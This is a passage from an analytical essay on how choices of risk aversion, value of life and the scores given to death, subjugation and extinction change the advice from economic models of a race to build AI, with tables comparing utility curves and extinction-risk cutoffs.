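| 90% | 0.0005% | 65% |

Currie's equations leave out part of the reason to race. By the draft's definitions, a follower who overtakes uses more AI than the leader would have, and so becomes richer than the leader would have been. Including this extra wealth lowers the chance of survival at b = 0.3 from 25% to 9% under log utility, and from 88% to 85% with γ = 2.

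As b approaches 1, the loser's consumption approaches zero, and under log utility the amount of AI use needed to deter the follower grows without limit. The problem of an infinitely bad outcome recurs here, even though the model assigns death a finite utility. Currie avoids it by keeping b below 1.

Greater risk aversion makes players more careful in Currie's model, the opposite of its effect in the worked race. In the worked race, with γ = 2, avoiding a loss to a harsh rival justified any risk. In Currie's model, players with γ = 2 are far more careful than those with log utility, even when the loser gives up 90% (b = 0.9). The results differ because subjects in the worked race live on 1% of what people consume today, however rich the winner becomes, while the loser in Currie's model gets a fraction of the winner's consumption, which AI has already multiplied. With γ = 2 and b = 0.9, racing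 stops when the winner consumes about 72 times as much as people do today. The loser then consumes seven times as much as people do today and scores 6.86, almost as much as the winner's 6.99.

Currie's second model uses γ = 1.5 and changes the meaning of b. The loser now gets a fraction 1 − b of the winner's utility after AI arrives, rather than of the winner's consumption. With b at 0.3 and death still at 0, a loser who would have consumed ten times today's level by winning is as badly off as someone living on half of today's level. That is a 95% cut in consumption, against 30% for the same b in the first model. At b = 1 the loser's utility is 0, the same as death, so no defeat can rank below extinction.

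## Can data or theory settle where these outcomes belong?

The cutoffs in the worked race range from 0.02% to any risk at all, even though the probabilities in the race never change. Economists have published more than a thousand estimates of γ and many estimates of the value of a life. These estimates could narrow the range if they covered the outcomes in question, but nearly all come from people who were far from destitute and faced tiny risks of death.

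### What estimates of γ measure

Chetty (2006), in *A Bound on Risk Aversion Using Labor Supply Elasticities*, inferred γ from how people's working hours respond to wages. When wages rise by 1%, an hour of work buys 1% more, but workers also become richer, which lowers the value of an extra dollar by γ percent. If γ were well above 1, people would work much less when their wages rose, and labour studies do not find this. From 33 sets of published estimates, Chetty obtained an average γ of 0.71, with a range of 0.15 to 1.78. The average rises to 0.97 with the largest plausible allowance for people valuing consumption more while they work. Growiec and Prettner cite this study to support their range for γ, but both averages are below the 1.5 they treat as realistic.

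Asset prices imply higher values. Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova (2025), in *Relative Risk Aversion*, collected 1,021 estimates from 92 studies and found that publication bias makes published estimates too high on average. The values that modellers assume are higher still. After correcting for the bias, Elminejad and colleagues put the average at 1 in economics and between 2 and 7 in finance. That range covers every column of the tables for the worked race except the lowest, and extends far beyond the highest.

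Agreement on γ would not settle where the worst outcomes belong on the scale. Chetty's evidence comes from changes in wages and hours, and from falls in consumption of about 10% after people lose their jobs. His formula measures how sharply the utility curve bends at workers' actual incomes, without any assumption about its shape elsewhere.

Suppose researchers knew that γ is 2 at every consumption level between $20,000 and $80,000, which is half to twice today's $40,000, and that a year of life is worth six years of consumption. The table compares three curves that fit these facts. The first keeps γ at 2 everywhere, the second has a γ of 0.5 below $20,000, and the third switches to log utility above $80,000. The last two rows show the results for the worked race under each curve.

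| | γ = 2 everywhere | γ = 0.5 below $20,000 | Log utility above $80,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score at 1% of today's consumption | −93 | 1.6 | −93 |
| Score at half of today's | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Score at today's | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Score at twice today's | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Score at 100 times today's | 6.99 | 6.99 | 8.5 |
| Extinction cutoff, subjects on 1% | any risk | 5.2% | any risk |
| Extinction cutoff, subjects on half | 2.6% | 2.6% | 15% |

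These curves are identical between $20,000 and $80,000, so no choice that people make in that range can distinguish them. Yet if racing carries a 10% risk of extinction, the curves lead to different advice on whether to race. That advice depends on the curve below $20,000 if the rival would leave its subjects on $400 a year, and on the curve above $80,000 if they would keep half of today's consumption.

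Researchers could study people who already live on very little, as the Indian wage studies do at $778 a year. That would help estimate the bottom of the utility curve, though people who have always been poor may react to poverty differently from someone who fell into it from $40,000 a year.

Even complete data on choices would not be enough for a planner who adds up scores across people. Hammitt (2026), in *Judging Social Priority and the Marginal Utility of Income Among Individuals*, argues that choices between gambles reveal only which gambles a person prefers, and that many different scales of wellbeing fit the same preferences. He therefore considers it a logical error to infer from a person's risk aversion how quickly the wellbeing from an extra dollar declines. A person weighing their own gamble can ignore this, but it matters to an impartial planner because averaging the subjects'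 −93 with everyone else's +6.9 treats both as amounts of wellbeing. The philosophers John Broome and Matthew Adler connect preferences to wellbeing by assuming that people are neutral towards risks to their own wellbeing, which choices alone don't establish.

### From a risk of one in 10,000 to one in ten

The value of a life has a similar weakness. Córdoba and Ripoll illustrate the usual method with a worker who wants an extra $500 a year to accept an added 1-in-10,000 chance of a fatal accident. Together, 10,000 such workers would receive an extra $5 million, and one of them would be expected to die, so the value of a life is $5 million.

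To apply that figure to a 10% risk, a modeller has to assume that the utility curve is right for very large changes in consumption. A person on $40,000 a year, whose year of life is worth six years of consumption, needs 6% to 7% more consumption for life to accept a 1% chance of immediate death, whether γ is 1, 2 or 3. For a 10% chance, simple multiplication gives 60% more. The fitted curves give 95% more under log utility (γ = 1) and 200% more with γ = 2, while with γ = 3 no increase is enough.

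The modeller must also assume that harm is proportional to the size of the risk, which Córdoba and Ripoll reject. In the two-period version of their model, with their preferred parameters, an extra percentage point of survival is worth about 100 times as much when the chance of survival is 5% as when it is 95%. But the correction is small for the risks usually considered in models of AI. A 10% risk of death does about 9% more harm than scaling up the price of small risks would suggest, and a 50% risk about 70% more. For a 10% risk, the choice of γ matters much more than the assumption of proportional harm.

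Evidence on larger risks is mixed. In *Mortality Risk, Insurance, and the Value of Life*, Bauer, Lakdawalla and Reif (2018) built a model in which treating an illness can be worth up to five times as much as preventing it, for the same gain in length of life. The value of survival would then depend on the danger a person already faces. However, Córdoba and Ripoll note that US estimates based on wages are low where risks are very high, probably because people who mind danger least take the most dangerous jobs.

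Health researchers ask directly about large risks using a method called the standard gamble. The respondent imagines an illness and names the largest chance of immediate death they would accept from a treatment that otherwise cures it. A person who accepts 20% gives the illness a value of 0.8. Researchers could similarly ask what chance of death someone on $40,000 a year would accept for ten times as much consumption for life. The fitted curves' predictions range from 8% with γ = 3 to 28% under log utility. The answers would be hypothetical, but unlike wage data, they would concern the trade-off that the AI models need.

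### Separating risk from smoothing

Under CRRA, γ controls both how much a person dislikes gambles and how much they dislike uneven consumption over time. A person could easily dislike one much more than the other. Recursive preferences, which Larry Epstein, Stanley Zin and Philippe Weil developed around 1990, use a separate number for each.

The calculation has two steps. The person first replaces their uncertain future with the sure future that they would find equally good, using γ. They then combine it with this year's consumption, using a second number, σ, for their dislike of unevenness over time:

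sure equivalent: m = (E[V(next year)^(1−γ)])^(1/(1−γ))

value today: V = [(1 − β)·c^(1−σ) + β·m^(1−σ)]^(1/(1−σ))

Here E is the expected value and β is the weight on the future. If σ equals γ, the person chooses as they would under ordinary CRRA utility.

When γ and σ differ, people care when they learn their fate. Suppose someone will consume 5 this year and, depending on a coin toss, either 5 or nothing next year. Under expected utility, they don't care whether the toss happens now or next year. If σ is larger than γ, they prefer to wait. Córdoba and Ripoll cite studies in which many people at risk of Huntington's disease, an incurable inherited illness, refuse a test for it. In *How Much Would You Pay to Resolve Long-Run Risk?*, Epstein, Farhi and Strzalecki (2014) complain that economists often pick γ and σ without checking how much their model implies people would pay to learn their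 fate early.

*Risk Aversion and the Value of Life* (Córdoba and Ripoll, 2017) concludes that separating σ, the dislike of uneven consumption, from γ, the aversion to risk, allows a high σ without implausible values of life. With σ set at 1.25, the 2013 working paper found that a γ of 0.57 fits a US value of life of $4.5 million, 0.74 fits $9 million, and 0.85 fits about $36 million. Because γ is below 1 in each case, Córdoba and Ripoll can set break-even consumption at zero, so every life has a positive value. Their lowest value of a life is $26,000, in Zimbabwe. That is 153 times average income there, compared with 105 times in Luxembourg.

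This solves the problem at the bottom of the scale but creates another at the top. If a gamble is settled at once, and consumption is then constant for life, σ drops out and only γ matters. A person with a γ of 0.57 would accept a 63% chance of death for a tenfold rise in consumption. The figure is 45% with a γ of 0.74 and 13% under the earlier curve with γ = 2. In the worked race with subjects on $400 a year, the cutoff with a γ of 0.57 is 65%, and a large enough prize would justify any risk short of certain extinction.

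Setting γ at 2 in the recursive formula restores the old results, whatever σ is. If a year of life is worth six years of consumption, break-even consumption is $5,700 again and the largest acceptable risk is 1/7. Recursive preferences therefore change which evidence bears on where death belongs, from how people save to how they respond to risk, but they don't determine the answer.

*Recursive Preferences, the Value of Life, and Household Finance* (Bommier, Harenberg and colleagues, 2020) finds faults in both uses of the formula. Finance researchers usually set γ above 1 and leave out the value of death, which implicitly makes death infinitely good, so people in their models would be better off with shorter lives. Córdoba and Ripoll's combination, with γ below 1 and σ above 1, gives a lifetime value of zero whatever people consume when the risk of death rises with age, as it does in reality.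 Córdoba and Ripoll avoid this by adding a health term, but in their calibration better health lowers wellbeing.

Bommier and colleagues propose a different recursive form, under which no one chooses an option that turns out worse in every circumstance. It still needs a number for the gap between life and death, which they call an important preference parameter. They also attribute lives worse than death to the assumption that σ stays constant as consumption nears zero. The second curve in the table above avoids such lives by relaxing that assumption below $20,000.

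Growiec and Prettner warn that their results depend on using one number for both attitudes, and they add that it is unclear how differences between people would combine. They also propose that if society fears extinction more than its probability warrants, the extra fear should count as a higher discount rate. This is doubtful, because with γ = 2 their planner accepts more immediate risk when the discount rate is higher, so the extra fear would make the planner slightly more willing to gamble.

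### Bounding the scale at both ends

The main argument for using a utility function with an upper and a lower limit is that it always gives finite answers. The next table shows three such functions fitted to the same facts: today's life scores 6, a year of life is worth six years of consumption, and death scores 0, the lowest possible value. Consumption, c, is expressed as a multiple of today's level.

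| Function | Highest score | Cutoff, subjects on 1% | Cutoff, subjects on half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 − 1/c, never below 0 | 7 | 6.5% | 2.6% |
| 6.34 × (1 − e^(−2.92c)) | 6.3 | 5.1% | 1.2% |
| 7.2 × c/(c + 0.2) | 7.2 | 6.7% | 3.1% |

The cutoffs are now much closer together, and a state facing a 10% extinction risk should hold back in every case. Much of this agreement comes from the lower limit. A limit of 0 assumes that no life is worse than death. If the modeller lowers the first function's limit from 0 to −6, which corresponds to the floor that health researchers use, the cutoff for subjects on 1% rises from 6.5% to 11.5%, so the state should race.

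The position of the limits also determines how much anyone can still gain. Growiec and Prettner's function has both limits too when γ is above 1. But with γ = 2 and subsistence at a dollar a year, a person living on $47,000 a year already has 99.998% of the highest possible score.

### Why averaging over γ is not neutral

A modeller who can't choose between values of γ might average over them, but the result depends on what they average. Suppose they think log utility and γ = 2 are equally likely, and expect a victorious rival to leave its subjects half of today's consumption.

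| What the modeller averages | Extinction cutoff |
|---|---|
| The two values of γ, giving 1.5 | 6.8% |
| The two cutoffs, 23% and 2.6% | 13% |
| The two utility scores, scaled so that an extra dollar counts equally at $40,000 | 15% |
| The two utility scores, scaled so that an extra dollar counts equally at $400,000 | 5.2% |

With a 10% risk of extinction, two of these methods favour racing and two favour restraint. The last two rows differ only in the scale of the γ = 2 function, which is multiplied by ten in the last row. Multiplying a utility function by ten doesn't change the choices it implies on its own, so observed choices can't show which scale is right. The modeller also can't make the functions match at every income. Hammitt points out that when one function is more curved than another at every income, their levels can match at no more than two incomes and their slopes at no more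 than one.

Averaging utilities also doesn't produce a moderate planner. Let c be consumption as a multiple of today's. If we average log utility and utility with γ = 2, scaled so that an extra dollar counts equally in both at today's consumption, the relative risk aversion of the average is (c + 2)/(c + 1). That is 1.5 today, but it rises to 1.99 at 1% of today's consumption, close to γ = 2, and falls to 1.01 at a hundred times today's, close to log utility.

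At very low consumption, the function with the highest γ dominates even if the modeller gives it almost no weight. Under log utility, life on $400 a year scores 1.4. Moving 1% of the weight to γ = 3 lowers the score to −49. A weight of one in a billion on γ = 7, the top of the range that Elminejad and colleagues report for finance, would by itself subtract about 167 points.

A modeller could instead add up the probabilities of the γ values that favour racing, do the same for restraint, and choose the option with the higher total. This method needs no common scale, but it ignores how much is at stake under each value. A table with one column for each γ at least shows readers where the results differ.

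### What a model should report

Neither data nor theory fixes these scores, so modellers should state the ones they have chosen in units that readers can judge. They should give break-even consumption in dollars a day. A figure of $16 a day (γ = 2 in Jones's scale) or well under a cent a day (Growiec and Prettner's apparent threshold) shows readers what the model assumes about the lives of poor people, which the value of γ alone doesn't.

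The value of extinction is easiest to judge when it is stated as a multiple of the value of the same number of separate deaths, and leaving it implicit makes mistakes more likely. The blog post *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model* found that changing how population enters Jones's model moves the acceptable risk of extinction between 8% and 52%. One version takes the logarithm of population and sets today's population to 1, because adding a constant to a utility function is supposed to change nothing. But the logarithm of 1 is zero, and extinction is also assigned zero, so this version gives the people alive today no more value than extinction.

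A modeller needs to state the value of subjugation relative to death and life today, along with the consumption assumed for the subjects. The modeller can then report the score at which the advice changes. In the worked race with γ = 2 and a 10% risk of extinction, the state should race only if subjugation scores below −4.2, about 70% as far below death as life today is above it. If extinction is twice as bad as the individual deaths added together, the threshold falls to −15. Under log utility, no plausible score for subjugation changes the advice to race, but a low enough value for extinction does. If subjects consume half as much as people do today, the state should hold back once extinction is more than about three times as bad as the individual deaths added together.
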